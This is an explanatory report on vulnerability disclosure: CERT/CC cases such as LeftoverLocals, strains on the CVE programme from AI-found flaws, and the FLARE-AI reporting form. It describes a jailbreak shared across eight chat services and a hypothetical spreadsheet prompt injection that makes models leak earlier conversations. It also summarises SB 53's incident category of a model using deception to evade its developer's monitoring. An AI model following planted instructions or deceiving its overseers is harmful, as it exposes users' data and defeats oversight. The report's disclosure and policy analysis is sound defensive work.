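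Kaminsky had asked other researchers not to speculate about the details until his conference talk in August. The details leaked after 13 days, and working attack code followed almost at once. Administrators had had nearly two weeks to patch by then, though many had not.

The makers had more than three months, over twice CERT/CC's 45-day default. Strictly enforcing that default probably would not have produced a better result, since the makers wanted to fix the flaw and mainly needed to do it at the same time. CERT/CC could reach makers that Kaminsky did not know and publish one account that covered all of them. But Kaminsky and Vixie brought the main participants together, so they deserve at least as much credit for the secrecy and the timing.

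### Meltdown and Spectre

Ten years later, the world's main processor makers handled an equally widespread problem mostly without CERT/CC. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions it will need next and starts running them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory. Researchers at Google and several universities found that an attacker could use these traces to read passwords and other secrets. They named the two main forms of the attack Meltdown and Spectre.

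Google told Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws in their processors in June 2017. The companies brought in large customers and the makers of operating systems, and agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. But outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux, and on 2 January the press began to work out why. The companies disclosed the flaws the next day.

CERT/CC learned of the flaws at about the time the news broke. In its first note, it said that the only full solution was to replace the processor. This was roughly true from an engineering standpoint, but it was useless advice for someone running a hospital network, and CERT/CC soon changed the note to recommend the available updates. With six months' notice, or even two weeks', its analysts would presumably have recommended the updates from the start.

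Intel told members of Congress that it had not informed American cybersecurity officials earlier because it had no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws. The companies also had a practical reason to tell few people, since each additional person could leak the secret. They already knew whom to call at Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so they may have thought a coordinator could add little.

A coordinator could have asked who had been left out. Some smaller cloud companies and operating system projects learned of the flaws when the public did, so they could only start work once attackers could also read about them. Intel's largest customers had no particular reason to speak up for these smaller groups. A few big makers can run a private process well enough for themselves, and are more likely to want a coordinator when, as with DNS, they cannot identify everyone who needs the fix. Those left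 out have the most to gain from a neutral process, but they cannot ask for one because they do not know the flaw exists.

This problem can be harder for researchers who find a flaw in an AI technique rather than in one product, because there may be no list of the companies that use the technique.

### The CVE programme's funding scare

CERT/CC depends on the CVE programme, which CISA pays MITRE to run. The $57.8 million contract was due to expire on 16 April 2025, and MITRE warned the programme's board that the service might stop. CISA extended the contract hours before the deadline, for 11 months according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025).

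Matt Hartman, then CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, denied in *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program* that money had been the problem. He called it a contract administration issue that the agency had resolved in time. This may well be right, but users would still have lost the service if the agency had not resolved it.

Some of the programme's board members announced that they would form a CVE Foundation to take over. They had long worried about the sustainability and neutrality of a global resource with a single government sponsor, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). ASRS has the same weakness, since only the FAA funds it, but the rest of the world does not rely on ASRS as it does on CVE identifiers.

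The CVE programme's funding now looks safer. CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract to remove its expiry date, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). The article's unnamed sources said the programme had become a protected line in CISA's budget. This makes another sudden lapse less likely, but the programme still has only one government sponsor, and Congress can change CISA's budget.

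Europe now has its own vulnerability database, but it uses CVE identifiers, so it would help less than a fully separate system if the CVE programme stopped. CISA has promised better CVE records. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, found experts sceptical, partly because the plan did not address how records identify software and because CISA had not released the baseline figures needed to measure improvement. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that Lindsey Cerkovnik, the CISA official who oversaw this work, planned to start a new job in November.

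### CISA takes over its own cases

CISA has also taken on more of the coordination itself. On 17 September 2026 it launched VINCE-NT, which it owns and runs, to replace VINCE. CISA promises a simpler form, better sorting of urgent cases and more automation. *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026) reports that CISA did not answer questions about the security improvements or the use of automation before publication.

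CISA planned to move active cases to its new system, VINCE-NT, and leave old ones in VINCE. Poireault (2026) notes in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* that a coordinator would contact everyone with an active case. Since 17 November, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has had to use VINCE-NT. CERT/CC says that people can still contact it and use the old VINCE, and its published criteria for accepting reports have not visibly changed. It is unclear how many cases CERT/CC will keep handling now that CISA, its sponsor, has a separate system.

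The change matters for neutrality. CISA sells no software, so it has no commercial reason to hide a flaw, and it has much less power to punish software makers than the FAA has to punish pilots. But a researcher abroad might be more willing to send a report to an American university than to an American security agency. CERT/CC's sponsors could already receive early details, so the practical difference may be small, though it will seem larger to someone who has to choose between the two forms.

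CISA appears to want makers to use outside coordinators. In July 2026 it published guidance with the National Security Agency and three foreign partners. According to WaterISAC's summary, *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026), a maker can use a coordinator such as CISA to supplement or replace its own disclosure programme.

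### More reports than people can handle

AI models can now find software flaws much faster than people can repair them. Google's researchers counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026, more than 10,000 in July and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

Attackers are also exploiting more flaws, though the increase is smaller. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August, against 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), a post from the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, summarises the argument that more recorded vulnerabilities need not mean more risk. Part of the growth comes from organisations clearing old backlogs and cataloguing more of what they find. And once a friendly researcher finds a flaw and the maker fixes it, attackers can no longer use it against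 anyone who installs the fix.

Makers have to fix it first, and many are struggling. Directus' *AI is straining vulnerability disclosure for maintainers* (2026) gives one software company's figures:

| Reports received | Total | Published as real flaws | Share published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 37 | 19 | 51% |
| 2025 | 39 | 14 | 36% |
| January–June 2026 | 230 | 11 | 5% |

Directus published real flaws at a somewhat faster rate in 2026 than in 2025, but its staff had to read nearly 12 times as many reports a month to do it. The last row probably understates the value of the reports, since Directus says it accepted substantially more outside findings than in earlier years.

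The quality of AI-generated reports has since improved. Madison Ficorilli of GitHub, the code-hosting company, told a conference in August that the first four months of 2026 were full of inaccurate reports and that most later ones were valid. But she said the remaining bad reports can be very convincing (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Software maintainers sometimes find it quicker to fix a doubtful flaw than to prove that it isn't real.

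Some projects have banned AI-generated reports. At GNOME (2026), which makes desktop software for Linux, the person who handles security reports found AI-generated text in the overwhelming majority of them. Reports to a project with a ban now stay in GNOME's central security tracker, where they are closed at once. The project's maintainers learn that a report exists but cannot open it there if it is confidential. The ban is meant to save maintainers' time, but it can also prevent them from finding out about a real vulnerability.

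Coordinators have limited staff too. In August CISA's team had between 360 and 400 cases open at a time, which Cerkovnik said was clearly more than a year earlier. Participants at a CVE programme meeting in July said that the workload was hard to sustain and that automation had brought limited relief, according to CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026). The National Vulnerability Database, a government service that adds severity scores and product details to CVE records, no longer tries to add these to every record. It moved most of its backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

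The government's main response is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse led by the Treasury that opened in July 2026. It collects vulnerabilities found by AI, checks them and decides which to fix first. It also removes duplicates, which should spare maintainers from reading multiple reports of the same flaw. At its launch, it sent selected vulnerabilities to VINCE for coordinated disclosure. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the official promises overblown but thought the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first.

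The CVE programme has also given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign identifiers to some of the flaws their models find. This takes work off other organisations that issue identifiers, but maintainers still have to write the patches. Katie Noble, a board member who runs security response at Intel, said she did not think the programme could keep up.

Deadlines are a poor remedy for this shortage. A deadline works by getting a maker to put one flaw ahead of its other work, and a maintainer with 50 deadlines in the same month cannot put all 50 first. Longer deadlines give the maintainer more time, but they also give attackers with similar AI tools longer to find the same flaws. GNOME has chosen a shorter deadline, and its security team thinks this would probably suit the project even without the flood of AI-generated reports.

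## AI flaws reported to CERT/CC

CERT/CC also takes reports about AI systems, so its record shows how well a channel built for software can handle them. The channel has worked fairly well for faults in the chips and code that run AI models, but less well for problems with the models' behaviour.

### A response team for AI

In 2019 CERT/CC published a note about a weakness in Cylance's malware detector, which used machine learning. According to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), the weakness never received a CVE identifier. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021), by staff at Carnegie Mellon University's SEI, CERT/CC's parent institute, explored what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE identifiers. A Stanford working paper, *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, argued early on for applying existing disclosure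 policies to AI, partly because many organisations adopting AI were unaware of its weaknesses.

The SEI set up an AI Security Incident Response Team in 2023. It was partly running by August and fully running by October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. Anyone who finds an attack on an AI system or a vulnerability in one can report it through CERT/CC's ordinary form.

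The team was meant to cover all kinds of AI systems, from shopping and lifestyle platforms to critical infrastructure, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*. In practice it concentrated on systems used in defence and national security. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the team, said in 2024 that it counted ordinary software bugs, weaknesses that let someone manipulate a machine-learning model, and flaws that allow combined cyber and AI attacks as vulnerabilities. All three involve an attacker, so a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to a distressed user would not obviously have qualified.

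The university gave no case count when it announced the team or when it described the team's newest work in July 2026, so the team's workload is hard to compare with that of the rest of CERT/CC.

### What the team learned

McIlvenny and her colleague Gregory Touhill presented eight lessons at the 2024 RSA Conference, a security industry meeting, when the team was just over six months old.

Their first lesson was that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities, which is often true. In early 2025, CERT/CC published notes about PandasAI, a data analysis tool that an attacker could trick into running code, and about several bugs in PyTorch Lightning, a package for training models. Analysts can handle such bugs much as they would a bug in a web browser.

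McIlvenny and Touhill also reported that vulnerabilities occur throughout an AI system, and that security processes are mature and should keep evolving to support AI. The conclusion about processes is plausible, but it also favors their institute, which runs such a process.

The team found that AI systems differ from ordinary computer systems in several ways, and that their complexity makes it harder to sort reports and diagnose faults. For example, a wrong answer could come from the model, its training data, the software around it or a document the model has just processed. The team also found that tools for identifying AI vulnerabilities were not yet good enough.

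The remaining lessons, on prevention, were that AI developers need secure-development training designed for them and that staged attacks throughout development can expose serious weaknesses early. McIlvenny expected at least 20% of the team's structure to change.

*Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro, counted 2,130 AI-related CVE records in 2025, 34.6% more than the year before. CERT/CC has also published notes about chat models' safeguards. By July 2026 it was accepting reports from FLARE-AI, the shared reporting form, through VINCE.

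### LeftoverLocals, a leak from graphics chips

Graphics chips do most of the computation for AI models. Each has a small, fast working area called local memory, and on some chips one program could read data another had left there. The security firm Trail of Bits found this vulnerability and named it LeftoverLocals. An attacker who shared a chip with a chatbot user could reconstruct the chatbot's replies. On one AMD card, about 181 megabytes leaked for each question, according to the firm's *LeftoverLocals* (2024).

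Trail of Bits reported the leak to CERT/CC on 8 September 2023. CERT/CC acknowledged the report three days later, began contacting makers and set a provisional publication date of 11 December, which allowed about twice its default 45 days. AMD and Qualcomm acknowledged the report within a week of its submission. On 22 September the case also went to Khronos, the group behind several standards for programming these chips. In November some makers wanted more time, and Trail of Bits moved publication to 16 January 2024.

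CERT/CC printed several companies' statements with its note, and Trail of Bits described other responses:

| Company | Response |
|---|---|
| AMD | Confirmed that its devices were affected and was still investigating remedies at publication |
| Apple | Did not respond until 13 January, then said its A17 and M3 chips contained fixes |
| Qualcomm | Issued a firmware patch for some devices |
| Imagination | Released a fix in December 2023 |
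| Google | Planned ChromeOS updates for the day of publication |
| Microsoft | Called the behaviour "by design" and closed its case |
| NVIDIA and Arm | Said their chips were not affected |
| Intel | Did not respond, though Trail of Bits found no leak on the Intel chip it tested |

This was a good result because the companies had about four months to work on the problem in private, and the public got one identifier, CVE-2023-4969, for a leak that affected several makers. Apple did not reply to repeated attempts at contact until three days before publication, which suggests that the deadline mattered.

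The correction was incomplete, however. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes the company's eventual remedy, a new operating mode that prevents programs from running on the chip in parallel and clears data between them. Until a chip maker supplied a patch, developers could protect themselves only by rewriting their code to clear the memory, which Trail of Bits thought many users would find difficult. CERT/CC expected that chip makers, library developers, programmers and standards bodies would have to cooperate on a full solution.

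Apple had not told Trail of Bits which devices had received which patches, but Trail of Bits could check the repairs itself. When it repeated its test on 10 January, an iPad Air no longer leaked data but a MacBook Air still did.

### A weakness shared by eight chat services

On 25 April 2025 CERT/CC published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, a note about two jailbreaks that two people had reported separately. One worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral, and the other worked on all of these except Meta AI.

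CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low severity on their own. It was more concerned that almost identical wording worked on so many companies' models, which suggested a shared weakness. If the finder had told only OpenAI, the seven other affected services would not have been informed.

CERT/CC notified DeepSeek and Anthropic on 6 March, 50 days before it published its note (Cullen, 2025). DeepSeek replied on 27 March that the model had made up the "internal parameters" and hidden instructions in the reporter's example, so no information had leaked. It considered the report a traditional jailbreak, not a vulnerability in the system's architecture, and said it would keep improving the model's protection.

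CERT/CC wrote that various companies had sent statements and changed their services to block the jailbreaks, but it published only DeepSeek's statement and did not name the companies that had made changes. It had received no statement from Anthropic. The jailbreaks received no CVE identifiers.

The note is also inconsistent about DeepSeek. CERT/CC names DeepSeek among the services affected by both jailbreaks, but its list of company responses gives DeepSeek's status as "not affected" for one and "unknown" for the other. The most likely explanation is that the description reflects what the reporters found and the status reflects DeepSeek's answer. Someone deciding whether to use DeepSeek would not know which to believe.

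A leak of private conversations is more serious than a low-severity jailbreak and may well deserve more effort, but that difference in severity does not explain why outsiders learned so little about the repairs in 2025.

### Where the software model strains

**Flaw or intended behaviour.** Microsoft's "by design" shows that companies can disagree about whether something is a flaw even when the problem is in hardware. Disagreement over AI models is more basic because developers build them for different purposes. Cattell and colleagues compare Llama 2, which Meta released with extensive documentation of its intended use, with a Mistral base model meant for other companies to adapt and build into their own systems. An output that is normal for one of these models could be a flaw in the other.

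AI models behave statistically, so developers and users expect some mistakes. The maker of a spam filter learns very little from one spam message that gets through, and even thousands may only justify adding examples to the training data. But a reliable way to get any message past the filter is worth reporting, and some other failures are unacceptable even once.

Rare failures are also hard to confirm. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a question 2% of the time. An analyst who asks the question 50 times has a 36% chance of seeing no dangerous answer (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36), and might reject a valid report. The analyst would need about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

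A report can also overstate a flaw. A reporter who shows ten biased answers may have left out thousands of fair ones. The developer might then be right to reject the report on statistical grounds, but often only the developer has the data to show this.

Outsiders often cannot verify a fix to a chat model. Trail of Bits could test Apple's repair because it had the devices, but most people use a chat model through the developer's servers. They cannot see which version they are using, and the developer can change it at any time. If a jailbreak stops working, the developer may have corrected the underlying weakness or only blocked the reported wording. If the jailbreak worked only some of the time, the developer may have changed nothing.

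**Several companies in one product.** In September 2025 Google fixed a flaw in how its cloud service handled certain web requests. The flaw affected models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Qwen, and Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* record that Google fixed them on separate schedules. A customer who noticed a problem with Claude on the service might reasonably have reported it to Anthropic, but only Google could fix it.

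The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A hiring model that ranks women below equally qualified men doesn't fit this definition, because nobody has attacked it and it may be running exactly as its owner set it up. CERT/CC's form is poorly suited to reporting such a flaw because it includes a question about what an attacker would need.

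### A separate process for flaws

Cattell and colleagues propose a parallel system called coordinated flaw disclosure. They define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope, so a reporter does not have to show that an attacker could exploit it.

Under the proposal, each developer would publish a detailed *model card*, a document that describes what the model is for, how well it should perform and which known problems the developer does not expect to fix within a year. For example, the maker of a malware detector might promise that it will miss no more than 10% of malicious files for any customer with over 100 computers. A 30% miss rate for one such customer would then be a flaw, but a single missed file would not.

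A reporter would submit the inputs and the outputs that should not have occurred. The developer would check whether the examples supported the report and whether the behaviour conflicted with the model card. If the developer rejected the report, the reporter could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the developer's confidential data and recognise the flaw even if the developer objected. The system would keep the examples from accepted reports and periodically retest them, because a flaw that disappears from one version of a model can return in another.

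The panel is the most valuable part of this proposal. Under ordinary disclosure, if a company rejects a report, the person who submitted it can only publish it and argue in public. That works when readers can reproduce the problem, but a dispute about bias may depend on data that only the developer has.

The model card is a weaker foundation because the developer writes it. A company could reduce its number of flaws by promising less or by listing awkward problems as known. Cattell and colleagues offer a partial remedy. If enough people use a model for something that the card does not mention, reports about that use would also count. But someone would have to decide how many users are enough, and the developer usually has the best figures on how people use its model.

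The repeated tests also have a weakness. Cattell and colleagues want developers to add the reported examples to both their training and testing data, but a model trained on those examples may pass the test and still fail on slightly different ones. The panel would therefore need some examples that the developer had never seen.

The process was untested when they proposed it. Cattell later wrote in AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* that organisers were trying parts of it at the second Generative Red Team, an exercise in finding flaws in AI models. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a position paper, argues that applying cybersecurity's reporting practices to AI is doomed to fail and proposes an independent third party.

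### The case for extending the existing process

McIlvenny would rather adapt CERT/CC's existing process. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, she argues that someone who finds a problem in one model is not checking whether other companies' products share it. CERT/CC can check other companies' products, assign CVE identifiers and publish notes that reach the businesses building on the affected models. She wants AI researchers to learn from the security field and change its methods where necessary.

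LeftoverLocals supports her argument. A new body would have had to find the right contacts at each chip maker and persuade them that it would publish on time, whereas CERT/CC had been doing this for decades. The April 2025 note supports her argument less well, because CERT/CC notified companies about a shared weakness but assigned no identifiers and left readers unsure which companies had fixed what.

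The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Cattell describes flaw disclosure as the minimum set of changes needed to reuse the CVE process for machine learning, and McIlvenny also accepts that the process has to change. The remaining question is who decides when a company denies that a behaviour is a flaw. CERT/CC published DeepSeek's denial beside the reporters' finding without resolving the dispute, whereas an appeal panel would have had to resolve it.

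CERT/CC could add a panel without building a new reporting channel, but finding the staff time would be harder. An analyst may need to run a model 150 times to confirm one rare failure, then repeat the work for each company whose model might have the same failure. CERT/CC already declines some good software reports because it has too few people.

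## FLARE-AI, one report form for many recipients

CERT/CC can check whether several developers share a flaw only if someone reports it, and few AI researchers know they can report flaws there. FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is a website meant to make reporting easier. Anyone can fill in one form about a flaw in any general-purpose AI system and choose which developers, coordinators and public databases receive the report.

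Shayne Longpre of MIT, Elaine Zhu of Northeastern University, Carson Ezell of Harvard and Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face led the work and released the site on 1 July 2026. It grew out of a March 2025 proposal in which Longpre and Appel also called for a Disclosure Coordination Center to route reports.

Most of the builders work at universities and have no stake in hiding a developer's flaws. Hugging Face and Google, which also has an employee among the paper's authors, are less neutral because people can use the form to report problems with their systems. But neither company could easily use the site to hide a report, because the code is public, the site keeps no central store of reports and the person who found the problem can send copies to others.

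### Twelve ways to report a flaw

Before building the form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. Four belong to developers, including two run by OpenAI. MITRE ATLAS collects attacks on AI systems, and Mozilla's 0DIN pays people who find AI flaws. AVID, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database are public catalogues of AI failures. The OECD's framework is used by some governments and has no public form.

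| System | Anonymous reports | Route to publication | Process for sharing reports | Required fields | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google | No | Yes | Yes | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI, content | No | No | No | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| OpenAI, security | No | Yes | Yes | 4 | 7 |
| CERT/CC | Yes | Yes | Yes | 13 | 23–29 |
| CISA | No | No | Yes | 18–20 | 28–45 |
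| MITRE ATLAS | No | No | Yes | 15 | 53 |
| AVID | No | Yes | No | 6 | 13–19 |
| 0DIN | No | Yes | Yes | 9 | 10 |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Yes | No | 7 | 19 |
| AIAAIC | No | Yes | No | 9 | 10 |
| OECD | No | Yes | Yes | 7 | 29 |

Only three systems allow anonymity, while nine offer a route to publication and eight have a process for sharing reports with other organisations. An organisation with such a process may rarely use it. The developers' security forms are all marked "yes" for sharing, yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers tell their competitors about flaws. OpenAI's content form, which is meant for ordinary users, is the only system with a "no" in all three columns.

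Each system's rules about what it accepts can also be confusing. Google, for example, defines four kinds of attack that use a model's prompts but accepts only three of them through its security programme. A finder has to work out whether a report will be accepted before starting the form.

Recipients also badly want to know whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to, because that affects how urgently they need to act. Only CERT/CC and Google ask about this on their forms.

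The researchers looked at the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so some may have changed since.

### What finders and recipients wanted

Between June and August 2025 the builders consulted 49 people from 32 organisations and showed them early versions of the form. Security researchers tested it by reporting real flaws they had already found. Academics were the largest group, with 14 people, 12 of them from the builders' own universities. Nine people came from AI developers and four from CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE. The list has no category for ordinary users or for companies that deploy other people's models, so the builders had little direct evidence of what those groups need.

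Finders wanted a short form and warned that too many required questions would put people off, while recipients wanted enough detail to investigate. Developers asked for a way to identify the session where the flaw appeared, so they could find it in their logs. They also asked for the reporter's country, which can affect a developer's legal duties.

An outsider cannot always supply the details a developer wants. The draft asked what had caused the flaw, such as the training data or the instructions a developer gives the model before a conversation. Academics pointed out that a finder may have no way of knowing this, especially for a closed model.

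The two sides also disagreed about how people should answer the form's questions. Recipients preferred menus because software can sort fixed choices, while finders wanted room to describe problems that fit none of the choices. The builders combined menus with text boxes.

Reporters' fear of getting into trouble also influenced the design. The early version required contact details, which the builders later made optional. The label "policy violations" seemed to suggest that the reporter had done something wrong, so they changed it to "potential policy violations", which is only a slight improvement.

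### Filling in the form

The form has eight steps and begins with three yes-or-no questions. The first two ask whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. The answers sort reports into four types:

| | Someone could misuse the flaw | No misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has occurred | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| No harm so far | Vulnerability | Hazard |

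A finder therefore does not need to know these terms before starting.

The third question is whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. Possessing or sending such material can be a crime even for someone who only wants to report it. If the answer is yes, the form stops and directs the finder to the appropriate authorities. Of the 12 systems surveyed, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this.

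Child safety experts suggested letting finders send FLARE-AI a separate report that names the model and the type of problem but leaves out the material. The builders appear to have blocked these reports entirely. That is legally safer, but the developer may not learn that its model produces such images unless the finder or an authority tells it some other way.

Everyone else has to fill in six required fields, by the paper's main count: the reporter, the AI system, the type of flaw, a description, its impact and the time. The paper lists a "reporter identifier" as required but says contact details are optional, so the identifier presumably does not have to reveal a name.

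Optional questions can bring the total to about 30. They include how to reproduce the flaw, how often it occurs and whether the finder plans to publish it. Questions about attackers appear only if misuse is possible. When the finder selects a model, the form displays links to that developer's policies.

The finished report is a file in JSON, a text format that labels each answer so that software can read it. A second version, JSON-LD, links the labels to shared definitions. This would let a developer's software and a public database recognise, for example, that two reports refer to the same model. FLARE-AI can also convert a report into the format that CERT/CC uses.

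In the last step, the form suggests recipients based on the answers. It might suggest the developer of each model named in the report, CERT/CC for a vulnerability, or an incident database if someone has been harmed. The finder can change the selection or download the file without sending it to anyone.

### One flaw, three developers

Suppose a researcher discovers that a hidden instruction in a shared spreadsheet can make Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT send part of a user's earlier conversation to an outside website. As far as she knows, nobody has used this to steal anything. She answers "no" to harm, "yes" to misuse and "no" to abuse material, so the form treats her report as a vulnerability.

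She selects the three systems, describes the trick, chooses privacy as the impact and fills in the other required fields. She also adds optional details: the spreadsheet, the steps to reproduce the leak and the trick's success rate of 14 in 20 attempts on each model. She says she plans to publish within 30 days. The form suggests Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and CERT/CC as recipients.

If she reported the flaw to the three developers separately, she would have to complete at least 17 fields instead of six. Reporting it to CERT/CC as well would bring the number to 30.

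FLARE-AI saves her much less work if she files a thorough report. Together, the three developers' forms have 26 to 39 fields, compared with 17 to 30 for FLARE-AI, so she would fill in about nine fewer. She could also have copied many of her answers from one form to the next. The greater benefit is probably that she does not have to find each form and work out whether it accepts the flaw she is reporting. That benefit grows with the number of recipients.

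The form is less helpful to someone who cannot identify the model, as Hugging Face could not when it disclosed its breach two weeks after FLARE-AI's release. If a finder chooses "unknown", the form cannot suggest a developer, although it could still send the report to a coordinator. Longpre and colleagues also postpone addressing flaws that spread when one company builds on another's model. Deployers and their customers are likely to encounter such flaws.

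### What worked at launch

The researcher could not have relied on the site to deliver all four copies in July. Zhu and colleagues called it a demonstration and said it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the others, it listed suggested recipients and produced a file to download. She would still have had to contact them herself, and perhaps fill in their forms.

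The paper describes a more complete system, in which finders can choose from dozens of recipients and the site delivers reports through direct software connections and official email addresses. It also says that organisations had committed to take part, which does not mean their connections were working.

The connection to CERT/CC seems further along. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Greg Strom, an engineer at CERT/CC's parent institute, did the technical work to connect FLARE-AI to VINCE, where CERT/CC and the institute's AI response team review the reports. It is unclear whether FLARE-AI can also send reports to VINCE-NT, CISA's newer system.

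There are no known figures for how many reports have been sent through FLARE-AI, and no known example of a flaw being corrected because of one. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research whether the site increases reporting or helps recipients sort reports faster. Their test sessions revealed confusing terms and missing answer choices, which they fixed. The testers were experts who had agreed to help, so their willingness to finish the form is weak evidence that an ordinary user would.

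### What a router leaves to others

FLARE-AI finds recipients and gives them all the same information in the same format. It does not check whether a report is true. Knight (2026) writes in the WIRED article *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* that the site's open-source code allows others to verify an issue, but somebody still has to do the verification.

That work could multiply with the number of recipients. Daniel Stenberg runs curl, a data transfer tool with billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimates that each report takes hours or days to assess. If four recipients each spent four hours on the spreadsheet report, they would spend 16 hours in total. Twelve recipients would spend 48 hours, although the researcher would have done hardly any extra work.

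Better reports do not necessarily solve this. Stenberg finds that higher-quality reports take longer to assess, and that people using the same AI tools send duplicates. Filippo Valsorda, who formerly led security for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that the difficulty is now judging which reports are real. He thinks outsiders cannot help much with this unless the maintainers already trust them.

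Both are writing about conventional software, where maintainers can run the same AI tools as the finders. An AI developer cannot as easily discover how its chatbot responds to a distressed teenager or a patient asking about a rare disease, so it may still learn something new from outside reports. Some of the repeated checking is also necessary, because the spreadsheet trick might work on Claude and fail on Gemini, and each developer has to test its own model.

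FLARE-AI seems poorly equipped to handle duplicate reports. Security researchers warned the builders that many people might report the same flaw with slightly different examples, and suggested software that could recognise similar reports. The paper's list of major design changes does not include such software, and the site could hardly compare a new report with earlier ones because it keeps none. Each report has its own identifying number, which could show CERT/CC and OpenAI that they had received the same report, but not that two people had found the same flaw.

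A short report can also create more work for recipients than a long one. If the researcher had filled in only the required fields, she might have left out the spreadsheet or the steps needed to reproduce the leak. Recipients would then have to ask her for them, which they could not do if she had left no contact details. Longpre and colleagues accept that some recipients will need to follow up, but FLARE-AI, unlike NASA, has no analysts to phone the reporter.

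FLARE-AI protects finders mainly by collecting little about them. It does not require them to prove who they are, and its design includes automatic checks for personal details in their written answers. If a developer knows who a finder is, FLARE-AI cannot stop the developer from suing or banning them.

The paper's sample report shows how exposed a finder might be. The reporter describes extracting part of an OpenAI model, gives an email address, and says the attack may break the terms of service on reverse engineering. FLARE-AI could send that admission to several organisations at once. If a pilot admits a mistake to NASA, a regulation stops the FAA from using the report. Longpre and colleagues say safe harbour protections for good-faith researchers are essential and acknowledge that a reporting system does not settle questions of liability.

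FLARE-AI also does not set a deadline. It asks when the finder intends to publish, and CERT/CC can apply its usual 45-day deadline if it takes the case. Without CERT/CC, the researcher has to negotiate with three companies that may each want a different date. She also has to be careful about sending the report to a public database before the companies have fixed the flaw. The paper's design would give databases only the public information and developers the full technical details.

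The design also lets recipients send updates to finders and coordinators, but the launch announcement does not mention this feature. The site keeps no central record of what it sent, so it would have difficulty following up with a developer that never answered. The builders had a good reason not to keep one, since a collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. But there may then be no dated record outside the developer and the finder, unless the finder also sends the report to a body such as CERT/CC.

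Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that FLARE-AI could be useful, but that such projects often struggle with large numbers of minor reports and need the backing of credible, authoritative organisations. Several well-known organisations support FLARE-AI, but it cannot make any of them respond to a report. A bill introduced in Congress in June would create a voluntary federal reporting programme, according to the office of Rep. Deborah Ross, one of its sponsors.

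## Government channels for reports of AI incidents

Unlike FLARE-AI, a government can make developers respond to reports if its laws allow it. Some governments have begun taking reports about AI. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to accept reports of "critical safety incidents" from developers and any member of the public.

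Cal OES has no stake in any AI product, so it is neutral toward developers. It is less clearly neutral toward enforcement, because it can share reports with other state agencies, and the state's attorney general enforces SB 53.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
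- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
- A frontier model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to bring it out does not count.

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will, in a single incident, contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

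These thresholds leave out some alarming events. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft. It probably would not require a report of an autonomous cyberattack that did $900 million in damage and injured nobody either, unless the model had also deceived its developer. Only the item on deception can cover a hazard that has not yet caused harm.

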